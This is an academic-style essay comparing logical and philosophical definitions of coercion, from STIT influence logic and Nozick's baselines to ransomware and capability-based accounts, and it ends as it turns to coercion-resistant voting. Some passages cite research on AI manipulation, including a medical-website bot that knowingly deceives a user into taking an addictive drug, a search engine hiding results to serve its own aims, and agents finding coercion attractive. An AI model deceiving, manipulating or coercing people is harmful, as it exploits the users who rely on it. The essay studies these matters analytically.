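In these animations, blue can get in red's way or mislead red by seeming to help, but it never gives an order or makes a threat. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, a later and longer version of the work by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, models a blue agent that deliberately appears helpful while intending to hinder. Blue influences red's choices this way, but the model has no separate category for coercion.

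Its simulation could still help with a case that the plan-based rules handle badly, in which a subordinate would have agreed if merely asked. An observer could remove the commander, or replace his order with a request, and simulate what the marksmen would do. His authority made a difference only if they would not have fired without the order. But the simulation would need a realistic model of what the marksmen wanted. Removing the commander would also not be enough to identify coercion, because the marksmen's behaviour might change in the same way if he had persuaded or deceived them.

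## How a robber's threat changes what it is rational to choose

A robber points a gun at a woman and says, "Your money or your life." She hands over her wallet. The robber coerced her by making it much worse to keep the wallet. She could still either keep it or hand it over, so counting her options would not reveal the coercion.

Suppose losing the wallet is worth −100 to its owner and keeping it is worth 0. Once the robber has threatened to shoot her if she refuses, and she is sure he means it, keeping the wallet is worth −1000. The last row of the table replaces the robber with a collector who offers so much money that giving up the wallet is worth +50.

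| Situation | Keep the wallet | Hand it over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 0 | −100 | Keep it |
| The robber's threat | −1000 | −100 | Hand it over |
| The collector's reward | 0 | +50 | Hand it over |

The threat can work even if she doubts it. If she thinks the robber would shoot with probability p if she refuses, and that she will be safe if she complies, keeping the wallet is worth −1000p on average. That is worse than the −100 from handing it over whenever p is above 0.1.

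### Choices as sets of possible futures

In *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, Lorini and Sartor (2014) developed a logic for cases in which one agent changes what it is rational for another to choose. STIT stands for "seeing to it that", and STIT logics describe an action by what it guarantees, without naming the action.

Time in STIT branches like a tree. A moment is a point at which agents can choose, and a history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's choice rarely settles which history will happen. It narrows the possibilities to a set of histories, and other choices determine the rest. If the robber always carries out his threats, the encounter has four histories:

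- **h1:** The robber threatens the woman, and she hands over the wallet.
- **h2:** The robber threatens her, she keeps the wallet, and he shoots.
- **h3:** The robber walks past, and she gives him the wallet anyway.
- **h4:** The robber walks past, and she keeps the wallet.

At the first moment, the robber chooses between {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. If he threatens the victim, she chooses between {h1} and {h2}. If he walks past, she chooses between {h3} and {h4}.

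STIT assumes that agents choose independently, so when several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices is possible. This does not rule out coercion, because the assumption covers only simultaneous choices and the robber acts first. His choice can affect which choices his victim has a moment later and how good they are.

### Influence over a rational choice

Lorini and Sartor give each agent a set of one or more rational choices at each moment. They call a choice rational if, among the choices available, it fits the agent's own preferences, whatever those preferences are. The woman's rational choice is {h1} after a threat and {h4} if the robber walks past.

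In the formulas below, i is the agent that exerts influence, j is the target, and φ is a statement such as "the robber has the wallet". □φ means that φ holds in every history that passes through the current moment, and Xφ means that φ holds at the next step.

| Formula | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| [i stit]φ | φ holds in every history in i's current choice | i sees to it that φ |
| [i dstit]φ | [i stit]φ ∧ ¬□φ | i deliberately sees to it that φ, which was not inevitable |
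| [i rstit]φ | If i's current choice is rational, φ holds in every history in it | If i is choosing rationally, i sees to it that φ |
| [i rdstit]φ | If i's current choice is rational, [i dstit]φ | If i is choosing rationally, i deliberately sees to it that φ |
| [i infl j]φ | [i stit]X[j rdstit]φ | i influences j to bring about φ |
| [i sinfl j]φ | [i infl j]φ ∧ ¬□X[j rstit]φ | i strongly influences j to bring about φ |

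Lorini and Sartor prove that one agent can never see to it that another deliberately does something, which rules out the simpler statement that the robber sees to it that the woman deliberately hands over the wallet. If his choice guaranteed that she would hand it over, she would do so in every history passing through the moment when she chooses, because his earlier choice can't separate histories that divide only at that moment. Handing over the wallet would then be inevitable, and nobody can deliberately bring about something inevitable.

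Making the guarantee conditional on the target's rationality avoids the contradiction. The robber's threat leaves h1 and h2 open. In h1 the target chooses rationally and hands over the wallet deliberately, since she could have kept it. In h2 she does not choose rationally, so the guarantee does not apply. The robber therefore influences her to hand over the wallet. He also strongly influences her, because if he had walked past, her rational choice would have been to keep it.

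In Lorini and Sartor's own, much gentler example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table, and the second of two agents prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears. The first agent eats the apple. The second can still eat the pear, but its only rational choice is now the banana, so the first agent has influenced it to eat the banana. The influence is also strong, because the second agent would have taken the apple if the first had left it.

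The definition of strong influence handles some cases in which the target would have complied anyway. If the woman had already decided to give this man her wallet, handing it over would be rational with or without the threat, so the robber would influence her only in the weaker sense. The definition does not fully solve the problem of the subordinate who would have agreed if asked, because it requires only that some alternative would have led to a different result. The sergeant in the training exercise could have said nothing to Lopez, and Lopez would presumably have stayed put, so the sergeant strongly influences him even if a polite request would have worked just as well.

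The robber's influence exists in h2 as much as in h1, because the formula describes what a rational target would do. A woman who refuses and gets shot was still under influence to hand over her wallet. Before reporting that the robber forced her to hand it over, an observer also has to check that she did.

Considering which options are rational can give a different result from only counting the options available. Suppose a dispatcher threatens to withhold tomorrow's jobs unless a courier delivers a parcel, and the courier can take a toll bridge or a slower free road. If both routes are rational, the threat does not influence the courier to pay the toll. If the courier strongly prefers to save time, the bridge is its only rational choice, so the threat does influence it to pay the toll, even though the free road is open.

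An observer can check these formulas by hand for a tree of four histories. But deciding whether a STIT formula can be true at all is computationally hard, according to *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that*.

### How a free choice can have an outside cause

Lorini and Sartor take their view of freedom from the philosopher G. E. Moore. For Moore, someone could have done otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. On this view, other people can be among the causes of a voluntary act. Leibniz had made a similar point about laws, whose punishments and rewards are among the causes of what people willingly do. The woman's choice is free in Moore's sense because she would have kept the wallet if she had chosen to.

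In the logic, i influences j to bring about φ only if φ is still avoidable when j chooses. A robber who tears the wallet out of the woman's hand does not influence her to part with it, because he leaves her nothing to decide.

Lorini and Sartor later worked with Bonnet and Leturc on a logic that also represents what agents know and believe. Their paper, *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (2021), describes a persuaded agent as one that might have acted differently but found it rational to act as it did. In the paper's example, a bot on a medical website tells John that a certain drug will cure his back pain without causing addiction, although the bot knows that the drug is addictive. John believes it, buys the pills and starts taking them, though he could have declined. His wife Ann then learns that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so he stops.

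Both the bot and Ann influence John, but only the bot leaves him a choice. Bonnet and colleagues call Ann's method regimentation, which means influencing an agent by changing its available options. Ann would not count as influencing John under the 2014 definition, because once the pills are gone, he can't avoid going without them. The 2021 definition replaces [j rdstit] with [j rstit], which does not require that the target could have done otherwise. It counts Ann as influencing John because doing nothing is his only option, and is therefore automatically rational.

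Under the newer definition, a robber who snatches the wallet influences the woman to bring about its loss, simply because she can't prevent it. The older definition is therefore a better starting point for defining coercion by threat, where the target's decision matters. The newer one does improve on it by requiring the influencer to know what it is doing, so an agent that eats the last apple without knowing anyone else's tastes no longer influences anybody.

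### Rewards pass the same test

The collector's reward influences the woman exactly as the robber's threat does. After the offer, her only rational choice is to hand over the wallet, which she would otherwise have kept. The offer meets both definitions of influence, as well as the definition of strong influence.

Lorini and Sartor intended one concept to cover sanctions, incentives, threats and bribes. They suggest combining it with a logic of obligation to separate permissible from impermissible influence. But that would not identify coercion, because a bribe may be impermissible without coercing anyone, and a legitimate fine may be coercive even though it is permissible.

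One of the main uses of the logic in *Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) is to hold one agent responsible for causing another's violation through influence, as the law does with accomplices. Whether a thief was paid or threatened matters less for this purpose, because the person who pays and the person who threatens both cause the theft. It matters more for judging the thief, who has a much better excuse if threatened.

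We could also compare the best outcome the target can get with and without the other agent's intervention. The woman's best outcome falls from 0 to −100 when the robber threatens her and rises from 0 to +50 when the collector makes his offer. This comparison distinguishes the threat from the offer, but it assumes that the right baseline is the other agent doing nothing.

A loss alone is not enough for coercion, however. Suppose a guest values taking the last slice of cake at 5 and leaving it at 4, but the host's frown lowers the value of taking it to 3. The guest now rationally leaves the cake and is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a narrower sense of coercion that excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. A definition would therefore also need a standard for how much pressure counts as coercion.

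### A formula for coercion, with a robber in it

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, do define coercion formally, and use a robber with a gun to illustrate it. "BIAT" stands for "bringing it about that". Their formula says that agent i coerces agent j to bring about φ if, for some statement ψ,

Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼφ ∧ KⱼEᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ ∧ ψ)

Eᵈᵢφ means that i deliberately brings about φ, and Kⱼφ means that j knows φ. The extra statement ψ allows for other things i brings about by the same means. In words, the robber deliberately gets the woman to deliberately hand over her wallet, and makes sure she knows he is doing so. The formula for manipulation differs only in that the manipulator makes sure the target does not know.

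The knowledge condition makes sense for threats, since a threat can't influence a target who doesn't know about it. But although Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion in prose as influence "by means of pressure", their formula doesn't require pressure. The collector satisfies it if he openly gets the woman to sell. Their own example has the same problem. A seller tries to win a customer's trust, and in one scenario the customer buys the product without trusting him, knowing that he meant to make the sale. Leturc and Bonnet prove that the seller coerced the customer, even though he made no threat.

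Unlike STIT, their logic allows one agent to directly bring about another's deliberate act. They also prove that anyone who deliberately acts through another agent brings about the result himself, a principle they take from an old legal maxim. So when the robber succeeds, he counts as having brought about the loss of the wallet. The formula for influence doesn't imply this, since the woman might refuse.

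Leturc and Bonnet also think that the deliberative operator in STIT classifies too many results as deliberate. If a man crashes his car to claim the insurance and somebody dies, then on their reading of STIT he deliberately brought about both the crash and the death, because both were avoidable. This objection holds only if his choice guaranteed the death, since in STIT an agent does not bring about a result that might not have followed from his choice. But many side effects are certain. If the woman's bus ticket is in her wallet, STIT implies that she deliberately gave it to the robber, though she may not have thought about it.

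### A threat as a kind of persuasion

Bonnet and colleagues have no operator for coercion, but their definitions of persuasion and deception apply to the robber in a surprising way. They define them as follows, where Kᵖᵒˢᵗᵢ means that i knows something given the choice it has made, and Bⱼ means that j believes something:

- **Influence:** Kᵖᵒˢᵗᵢ[i dstit]X[j rstit]φ. Agent i knowingly sees to it that j will bring about φ if j is rational.
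- **Persuasion:** Kᵖᵒˢᵗᵢ[i dstit]XBⱼφ. Agent i knowingly sees to it that j will believe φ.
- **Deception:** Agent i persuades j of φ while believing that φ will be false.

In 2014, Lorini and Sartor allowed an influencer to change either the target's options or the payoffs of those options. The later paper divides influence into changing options and changing beliefs. In its model, each history has a fixed value for each agent, so the robber can't make a given history worse for the woman. He can only change which histories she considers plausible, by convincing her that he will shoot if she keeps the wallet. This is persuasion as Bonnet and colleagues define it, and it becomes influence because she acts on the belief.

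If the gun is empty and the robber has no other way to hurt her, he also deceives her. If he hasn't decided whether he would shoot, he persuades her without knowing whether what he tells her is true, which Bonnet and colleagues call smooth-talking. Most people would say that he coerces her in all of these cases. Coercion therefore can't be a separate category from persuasion and deception in this logic, because a threat usually involves one of them and sometimes both. It is distinguished by what the victim comes to believe, which is that the coercer will make her worse off if she refuses.

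A definition could require the robber to persuade the woman that he will harm her if she refuses, and to do so in order to get the wallet. Bonnet and colleagues' language can express her belief and the robber's knowledge of its effect. His purpose is harder to express because an agent can know that something will follow from its choice without aiming at it, as the car crash shows.

### Wood's single acceptable option

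The philosopher Allen Wood defines coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The coercer leaves the target's ability to decide intact and relies on the target to pick the only acceptable option. Carroll and colleagues note that this could make coercion attractive to an agent, because its results may be more certain than those of manipulation.

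"Acceptable" can't mean "rational" in Lorini and Sartor's sense. An agent with a clear favourite always has exactly one rational choice, so anyone who knew what they wanted would have only one acceptable option. The collector would also count as coercing the woman, because keeping the wallet is no longer her best choice.

A more promising reading sets a lowest acceptable value and accepts every option that reaches it. The result then depends on where the limit is:

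| Lowest acceptable value | Acceptable before anyone interferes | Acceptable after the threat | Acceptable after the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | Keep | Neither | Both |
| −500 | Both | Hand over | Both |
| −2000 | Both | Both | Both |

The limit of −500 gives the answers Wood would presumably want. The threat reduces the woman's acceptable choices from two to one, while the reward leaves both acceptable. The host's frown doesn't count as coercion either, because taking the cake is still acceptable.

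With a limit of −50, though, the threat leaves the woman no acceptable option, whereas Wood's definition, read literally, requires that she have one. This difference would matter most for the worst demands. Suppose the robber orders her to betray her brother, which is worth −700 to her, and the limit is −500. Betrayal and death are both unacceptable, so under the literal definition the robber does not coerce her. It would be better to require that the target have no acceptable alternative to complying, whether or not complying is acceptable.

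Wood's definition, as reported, also doesn't mention the coercer's purpose. Suppose the second agent in the fruit example is allergic to pears. If the first agent eats the apple, only the banana is left for the second agent to eat. The first agent would then have coerced it to eat the banana, even if the first agent only wanted an apple. Ann would also have coerced John, since she left him no way to take the pills. Calling this coercion is easier to accept because she meant to stop him, but she did it without threatening him.

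Carroll and colleagues draw a further distinction, under which a person who is aware of an attempt to influence them is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. This correctly classifies the collector's offer as persuasion, since the woman presumably welcomes it. But the distinction doesn't specify how an observer should recognise assent, which is a problem here because the woman says "All right, take it" to both the robber and the collector.

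Their search engine example is a difficult case for this test. They suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power over a user who relies on it by hiding results to serve its own objectives. This makes sense on Wood's definition, since the engine narrows the user's choices. But a user who doesn't know results are missing isn't aware of the influence, so by the awareness test it looks more like manipulation.

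### Targets who do not reason as assumed

A target with unusual preferences can still be rational. If the woman would rather die than give in to a robber, handing over the wallet might be worth −2000 to her. Her rational choice is then to keep it, and the robber has no influence over her in Lorini and Sartor's sense. This seems right, since his threat doesn't give her sufficient reason to comply.

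Panic is harder to represent. If the victim wants to live but freezes and keeps the wallet, the robber still counts under the formula as influencing her to hand it over, even though he gains nothing. If she panics at an obviously fake gun and hands over the wallet when she could have walked away, he does not count as influencing her, even though he frightened her into giving it up.

Rational targets can also differ in how they deal with doubt. Bonnet and colleagues define an optimistic agent as one that compares the best plausible outcome of each choice, and a pessimistic agent as one that compares the worst. An outcome is good if the agent gets what it likes and avoids what it dislikes, bad if it does neither, and neutral if it does only one. Suppose the woman wants to keep her money and not be shot, and thinks the robber may be bluffing. If he isn't bluffing and she refuses, he will shoot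 her and take the wallet anyway.

| Choice | Best plausible outcome | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the wallet | Good: unhurt, with her money | Bad: shot and robbed |
| Hand it over | Neutral: unhurt, without her money | Neutral: unhurt, without her money |

An optimistic woman keeps the wallet and a pessimistic one hands it over, so the same threat influences only the pessimist. If the robber convinced both women that he was certain to shoot if refused, he would influence both, because keeping the wallet would then have only a bad outcome.

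Neither type takes probabilities into account. The optimist would refuse even if she thought a bluff was barely plausible, and the pessimist would comply even if she thought a shot was barely plausible. Three values are also too few to rank being shot below losing the wallet. If the robber would shoot her and run away without the wallet, she would get one thing she wants and lose the other, so that outcome is neutral and ranks equally with handing over the wallet and walking home. Even a pessimist would then have no reason to comply, and the robber would not influence her. The numerical payoffs avoid this because they make being shot ten times as bad as losing the wallet.

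Lorini and Sartor's 2014 logic doesn't assume either type, because it takes each agent's set of rational choices as given. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain how that set follows from preferences over outcomes. A modeller could therefore put "hand over the wallet" in the set for the woman who panics at the fake gun, only because that is what she would do. Under the formula, the robber would then be influencing her, but "rational" would only mean "predictable". For a courier program with a known decision rule, a designer can work out the set from the payoffs. For a person, or a program whose decision rule nobody can inspect, an observer has to estimate it from past behaviour, which may include responses to earlier threats.

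## How ransomware and essential services show the need for a baseline

A robber threatens first and does harm only if the victim refuses, but a ransomware gang locks the victim's files first and then demands money for the key. Suppose a photographer's files are worth 2000 to her and the ransom is 500. If she pays, she has the files but is 500 poorer, which leaves her with 1500. If she refuses, she keeps her money but has no files, which is worth 0.

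| Her choice | Value to her | Compared with after the lockout (0) | Compared with before the lockout (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1500 | +1500 | −500 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | −2000 |

If the baseline is the victim's situation after the ransomware lockout, the ransom demand is an offer, because paying leaves her 1500 better off and refusing leaves her no worse off. If the baseline is her situation before the lockout, the demand is a threat, because she loses whether or not she pays.

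Comparing her best outcome with and without the gang's intervention separated the robber from the collector, but it doesn't settle this case because the gang intervened twice, first with the lockout and then with the message. If the gang had locked her out but sent no message, her best outcome would be 0, so the message seems to have helped her. If it had done neither, her best outcome would be 2000.

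Two other demands give her the same payoffs. In one, her disk fails and a repair firm asks 500 to recover the files. In the other, a storage company locks her account because she owes it 500. A program given only the payoffs at the moment of the demand would have to treat the gang, the repair firm and the storage company alike. The wording of the demands would not help much to tell them apart either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Anyone who promises to supply something for a price also implies that those who don't pay will go without.

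Under the encyclopedia's test, a proposal is a threat if the consequence the target likes less is worse than the baseline. Any proposal that combines a reward for complying with a penalty for refusing is therefore also a threat. In all three of the photographer's cases, the consequence she likes less is going without her files, so the verdict depends only on whether the baseline includes them.

### Nozick's conditions and his two baselines

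Nozick's analysis concerns an act A that the coercer wants to prevent, which for the gang is refusing to pay. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, reconstructs his conditions roughly as follows:

1. The coercer knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if the target does A.
2. The consequence makes A substantially less attractive to the target.
3. Part of the coercer's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A less attractive to the target.
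4. The target does not do A.
5. Part of the target's reason is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. The target knows that the coercer has threatened them.
7. The target would be worse off for having done A and suffered the consequence.

If the photographer restores her files from a backup and ignores the message, condition 4 fails and nobody has coerced her. If she pays only because she feels sorry for the gang, condition 5 fails. Condition 7 excludes cases like Nozick's example of a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker says another word. The speaker may well stop, but he would have been no worse off talking to someone who couldn't hear him than keeping quiet.

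Condition 3 separates threats from warnings. An employer who would rather stay in business but commits to closing if the workers elect a union is threatening them, while one who would close anyway and merely tells them so is warning them. In a third case, which the handout treats as disputed, the employer would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote. The same doubt would arise over a storage company that deletes inactive accounts to free up space and emails the owners first, hoping some will pay for an upgrade.

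The word "threatens" in condition 1 requires a baseline. Nozick compares the consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. The ransom demand is a threat on both readings, because people can usually use their own files and are entitled to do so.

The two readings give different answers in Nozick's best-known case. A slave owner beats his slave every day, regardless of what the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick resolves this by using whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

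In his other case, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also carry out an assault. Compared with the usual course of events, the demand is a threat. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell no drugs at all, and compared with that baseline the demand would be an offer. The addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that is the baseline used, and this too is a threat.

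Michael Gorr asked why the target's preferences should matter only when the two baselines disagree, and proposed using them every time. But customers would prefer free electricity, so his proposal makes free electricity the baseline. A power company that cuts off people who don't pay would then be threatening them, and the storage company would be threatening the photographer.

The usual course of events is also a flawed baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, repeats Frankfurt's objection that it turns a shopkeeper's price rise into a threat, even if customers can buy the same thing more cheaply next door. It would also be risky for software to learn this baseline from records. Suppose the gang locks a company's files on the first of every month, and the company always pays. One month the gang proposes to skip the next attack in return for a list of customers. An agent that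 learned what is normal from the company's logs would classify this as an offer, just as someone who looked only at how often the slave owner beats the slave would classify his proposal as an offer.

### A definition based on what people are able to do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a more formal definition that draws on both Nozick and Wertheimer. It builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, not just by what they own. The agents in the paper are all human, though the pressure on them may come through software.

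| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| x | The resources a person has | Money, a camera, the files |
| X | All the sets of resources the person could get | What she could buy or borrow |
| c | The person's own characteristics | Skill at editing |
| s | The conditions of the person's society | Publishers that accept digital work |
| f, F | A way of using resources, and the set of all such ways | Turning the files into a book |
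| b | What the person ends up doing and being | Being a published author |
| B | Every b that matters to some plausible life plan | |
| Q | The person's freedom: every b they can choose | |
| v | A rating of each b against each of the person's life goals | Scores for work and for family |
| M(Q, v) | The options in Q that no other option beats | |

The person can choose x and f but not c or s, at least in the short run. The last rows are related as follows:

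Q = {b ∈ B | ∃f ∈ F ∃x ∈ X (b = f(x; s, c))}

M(Q, v) = {b ∈ Q | ¬∃b′ ∈ Q (v(b′) ≻ v(b))}

Here v(b′) ≻ v(b) means that b′ is at least as good as b for every goal and better for at least one. London and Heidari avoid combining the goals into a single number because they don't want to assume that people can trade off every part of their lives against every other.

Suppose the photographer's goals are work and family, and she has three ways to spend the month. Finishing a book of her pictures scores 8 for work and 3 for family, or (8, 3). A long visit to her parents scores (3, 8), and sorting old invoices scores (3, 3). The book beats the invoices, but neither the book nor the visit beats the other, so M(Q, v) contains the book and the visit.

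M(Q, v) is the benchmark for whether an interaction leaves her worse off. If Q′ is what she can choose afterwards, London and Heidari require that

∀b ∈ M(Q, v) ∃b′ ∈ Q′ (v(b′) ⪰ v(b))

This means that for each of her best options before the interaction, she must have an option afterwards that is at least as good for every goal. If the gang locks the pictures and she refuses to pay, only the visit and the invoices are left, and neither reaches the book's score of 8 for work. Paying may not fully restore her position either. If the 500 was for a family holiday, finishing the book might now score only (8, 2).

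In the paper's definition, j coerces i by getting i to choose from a restricted set of options, either by force or by threatening to make i worse off for choosing anything else. i must consider the threatened Q′ worse than the initial Q on some dimension, and j must have no independent right to impose Q′.

Ransomware meets the definition if "initial" means before the lockout. The gang's software restricts what the photographer can do until she does what the gang wants, and the gang has no right to do this. But if "initial" means when the message appears, the initial Q already lacks the book, and the message only adds an option. London and Heidari leave the choice of time span open and note that it is ethically significant. Applying the formal definition therefore still requires choosing between the two columns of the first table.

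The seriousness of coercion depends on what the target values. If the gang had locked only the invoices, M(Q, v) would be unchanged. The photographer might still have a passing preference for keeping them. London and Heidari write such preferences as u, to distinguish them from her considered values, v. Pressure that affects only u is a less serious kind of coercion, over matters such as where to eat or where to sit at an event.

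Zimmerman would not call every such case coercion. For him, complying must be considerably better for the target than refusing:

u(comply and avoid the penalty) − u(refuse and suffer it) ≥ n

His u is an ordinary utility, and n is a threshold that he leaves vague. Someone who hands over money to stop a stranger from tying their shoelaces together falls below the threshold. A ransom of 500 gives a difference of 1500 − 0 = 1500, which is probably above it. But if the gang raised the ransom to 1990, the difference would shrink to 10, so a greedier gang would be less likely to count as coercing her. Zimmerman has a similar case, a demand for $199 backed by a threat to throw ink on a $200 blazer, and admits that his intuitions about it are unclear. Measuring the threatened loss from the baseline would be better, because that loss is 2000 whatever the ransom.

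The clause about rights separates the gang from the storage company. Both shrink Q in the same way, but the company presumably has a right to lock an overdue account. In a footnote, however, London and Heidari say that prison officials may coerce inmates without doing wrong, because they have a prior right to restrain them. Under the definition, that right would mean the officials weren't coercing the inmates at all.

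### Services that people cannot do without

London and Heidari also give an example without a break-in. As employers move their job openings online, a few websites may become the only practical way to find work. The firms that run these sites could then demand more and more personal data from applicants and lock out anyone who refuses.

Suppose an applicant cares about her career and her privacy, and we score each outcome as (career, privacy). When employers advertised in newspapers, she could get (7, 8). Now she can register and hand over her data, which gives her (7, 3), or not register, which gives her (2, 8). If newspapers are the baseline, she is worse off either way.

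Baselines other than newspapers are also possible. If the site asked only for a CV last year, measuring against the usual course of events makes this year's demand a threat, but it also makes the shopkeeper's new prices a threat. If the site publishes openings that employers would otherwise have filled through friends, the applicant gains by registering, compared with a world without the site. If a private firm may set whatever terms it likes for its own service, it has an independent right to deny her access, and under London and Heidari's definition it does not coerce her, however much she needs the job.

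They evidently don't think such a right is unlimited. They hold elsewhere in the paper that everyone is entitled to at least one available life that meets a minimum level of basic capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment. Losing all access to work could leave someone without such a life. This might be a reason to deny that the firm has the right, but it would protect only applicants whom the lockout pushes below the minimum.

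Zimmerman offers a way to judge the site without asking about rights. He keeps the usual course of events as the baseline and accepts that a welcome proposal is an offer. In his view, an offer is still coercive if the target would strongly prefer another feasible starting point and the person making the offer actively prevents the target from having it. The slave owner's proposal is a coercive offer because the owner prevents the slave from being free. The cost of freeing the slave doesn't make freedom unfeasible, since the person preventing it can't use the expense as an excuse.

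In one of Zimmerman's examples, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island, and then offers him a bad job in his factory there. A second factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Both exploit the worker, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him. He makes the same distinction between a trader who buys up all the penicillin to sell it at an outrageous price and a trader who charges that price because an accident has destroyed everyone else's supply.

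On this account, a job site that demanded applicants' data would coerce them if it had signed exclusive contracts with every large employer. It would merely exploit them if it were the only site left because its rivals had failed on their own. Zimmerman also thinks intention matters in at least some cases. A prosecutor's plea offer is coercive if he brought a serious charge to frighten the accused into accepting it, but not if he brought the charge because he can prove it. An observer might therefore also have to find out whether the site wanted exclusive contracts in order to get the data.

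As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joan McGregor's account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, the stronger party has influence over whether some significant evil happens to the weaker party, and it takes advantage of this. The account does not depend on how the site came to dominate. Both job sites would count as coercive if losing access to work is a significant evil. The second factory owner would also count as coercive.

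### Whether the definition should mention rights

The storage company case shows most clearly how the accounts differ. The table classifies the photographer's three cases under three baselines. The middle baseline removes only the lock, if the party making the demand imposed one.

| Who demands the 500 | Just before the demand | Without that party's lock | What she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
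| Ransomware gang | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Repair firm | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Storage company | Offer | Threat | Offer |

Philosophers call a definition moralized if it depends on rights or wrongs, as the last column does. The most influential is Wertheimer's, which defines a threat as a proposal to make the target worse off than it ought to be, often by violating its rights. This definition fits many ordinary judgments. According to Kiener's *Coercion* for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders point out that "sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive, while "do your job or I will fire you" does not.

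A moralized baseline also turns disputes about rights into disputes about coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* give the example of a passer-by who could easily save someone from drowning but demands a fortune first. If the swimmer has no right to be rescued, the passer-by is not making a threat and so is not coercing the swimmer. Blackmail is also a difficult case. Suppose the gang finds evidence of tax fraud in the photographer's files and threatens to report it unless she pays. She has no right to their silence, so some moralized accounts add that a threat to do something permissible can still be illegitimate if the coercer ties it to an unrelated demand.

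Zimmerman has a deeper objection. People argue about whether employers coerce workers because they expect the answer to help decide whether the employers are doing wrong. The answer can't help with that if the observer has to decide whether the employers are doing wrong first. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is also a counterexample, since the officer seems to coerce the suspect even if the threat is entirely legitimate.

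A non-moralized definition can give that result, but it must then also count the storage company as coercing the photographer. Zimmerman considers a similar case. A man steals a car and relies on it for years. The owner takes it back, then offers to return it if the man does some unpleasant job. Zimmerman isn't sure whether this is coercive, and says that if his theory is otherwise the best explanation, we may have to give up a few intuitions.

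Feinberg's account is also non-moralized but has no baseline. In his account, coercion depends on how much pressure the target feels, so a sufficiently tempting offer can coerce, and so can a threat to pat someone on the back if the person is terrified of it.

Anderson looks for a power to enforce decisions through force, violence or the threat of them. The gang has something like this power, because it can keep the files locked whatever the photographer wants. The job site's power is economic, so it fits McGregor's account better than Anderson's. Neither account compares the target's position with a baseline, but an observer still has to decide how large a difference in power coercion requires, or which evils are significant.

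### What an artificial agent would have to know

| Account | What the agent must know | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Usual course of events | How the parties have dealt with each other before | Treating regular abuse as normal |
| The target's preferred baseline (Gorr) | What the target wants from the other party | Treating ordinary charges as threats |
| Active prevention (Zimmerman) | What the target could otherwise have had, who prevented it, and sometimes why | Treating justified restrictions as coercion |
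| Rights (Wertheimer) | Who is entitled to what | Repeating the errors of whoever listed the rights |
| Power (Anderson, McGregor) | What each party can do to the other, and where else the target could go | Treating ordinary dealings between unequal parties as coercion |

London and Heidari's model would require more than any single row, because the agent would need to know Q, the target's life goals and the coercer's rights. They say they don't intend anyone to automate the model at present, and they expect anyone who tries to face both ethical and technical difficulties.

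Rights may be easier to check in software than they seem, because computer systems often list permissions explicitly. A program could distinguish the gang from the storage company by checking whether whoever locked the files had permission to do so. But this leaves the moral judgment to whoever wrote the list. The law supported slave owners, so a program that took its permissions from that law would not have classified the slave owner's proposal as a threat.

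The same problem would arise among cooperating agents. Carroll and colleagues name coercion as a potential problem in such settings because punishment is an important part of how game theorists analyse them. Suppose two delivery programs share traffic data every day, and one announces that it will stop sharing if the other does. This is a threat if the baseline is what usually happens. If the baseline is instead what each program is entitled to, and neither is entitled to the other's data without sharing its own, the announcement only restates the terms.

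A definition can avoid moral judgments if its purpose is modest enough. An agent could record, without taking a view on rights, that one party restricted another's options and then demanded something for lifting the restriction. That would cover the gang and the storage company and leave out the repair firm. A person, or a separate rule, could then decide whether the restriction was legitimate. Splitting London and Heidari's definition this way would also let them say that prison officials coerce inmates rightfully. The judgment about legitimacy is hard to avoid if the verdict is meant to settle blame or consent. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moralized accounts often admit that they can't directly explain when coercion excuses someone or invalidates their consent.

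Even the first step involves a judgment in the case of the job site. The site may never have taken away an option that anyone had the day before, but it may have drawn employers away from the newspapers over ten years. Whether it restricted the applicant's options depends on how far back the comparison goes. An agent could report the result for several starting dates, but someone would still have to choose which one counts.

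## What it means for a voting system to resist coercion

The designer of a voting system can avoid the argument about baselines. Suppose an employer tells a worker to vote for candidate A, but she prefers B. He may threaten to fire her if she disobeys or promise her a bonus if she complies. Neither gives a well-informed worker a reason to obey unless he can find out something about how she voted. Researchers on electronic voting therefore say that a system resists coercion if she can vote for B without the employer being able to tell that she disobeyed.

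### Secrecy, receipts and obedience

Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, defines this property alongside two weaker ones:

- **Ballot secrecy:** The system does not reveal how a particular voter voted.
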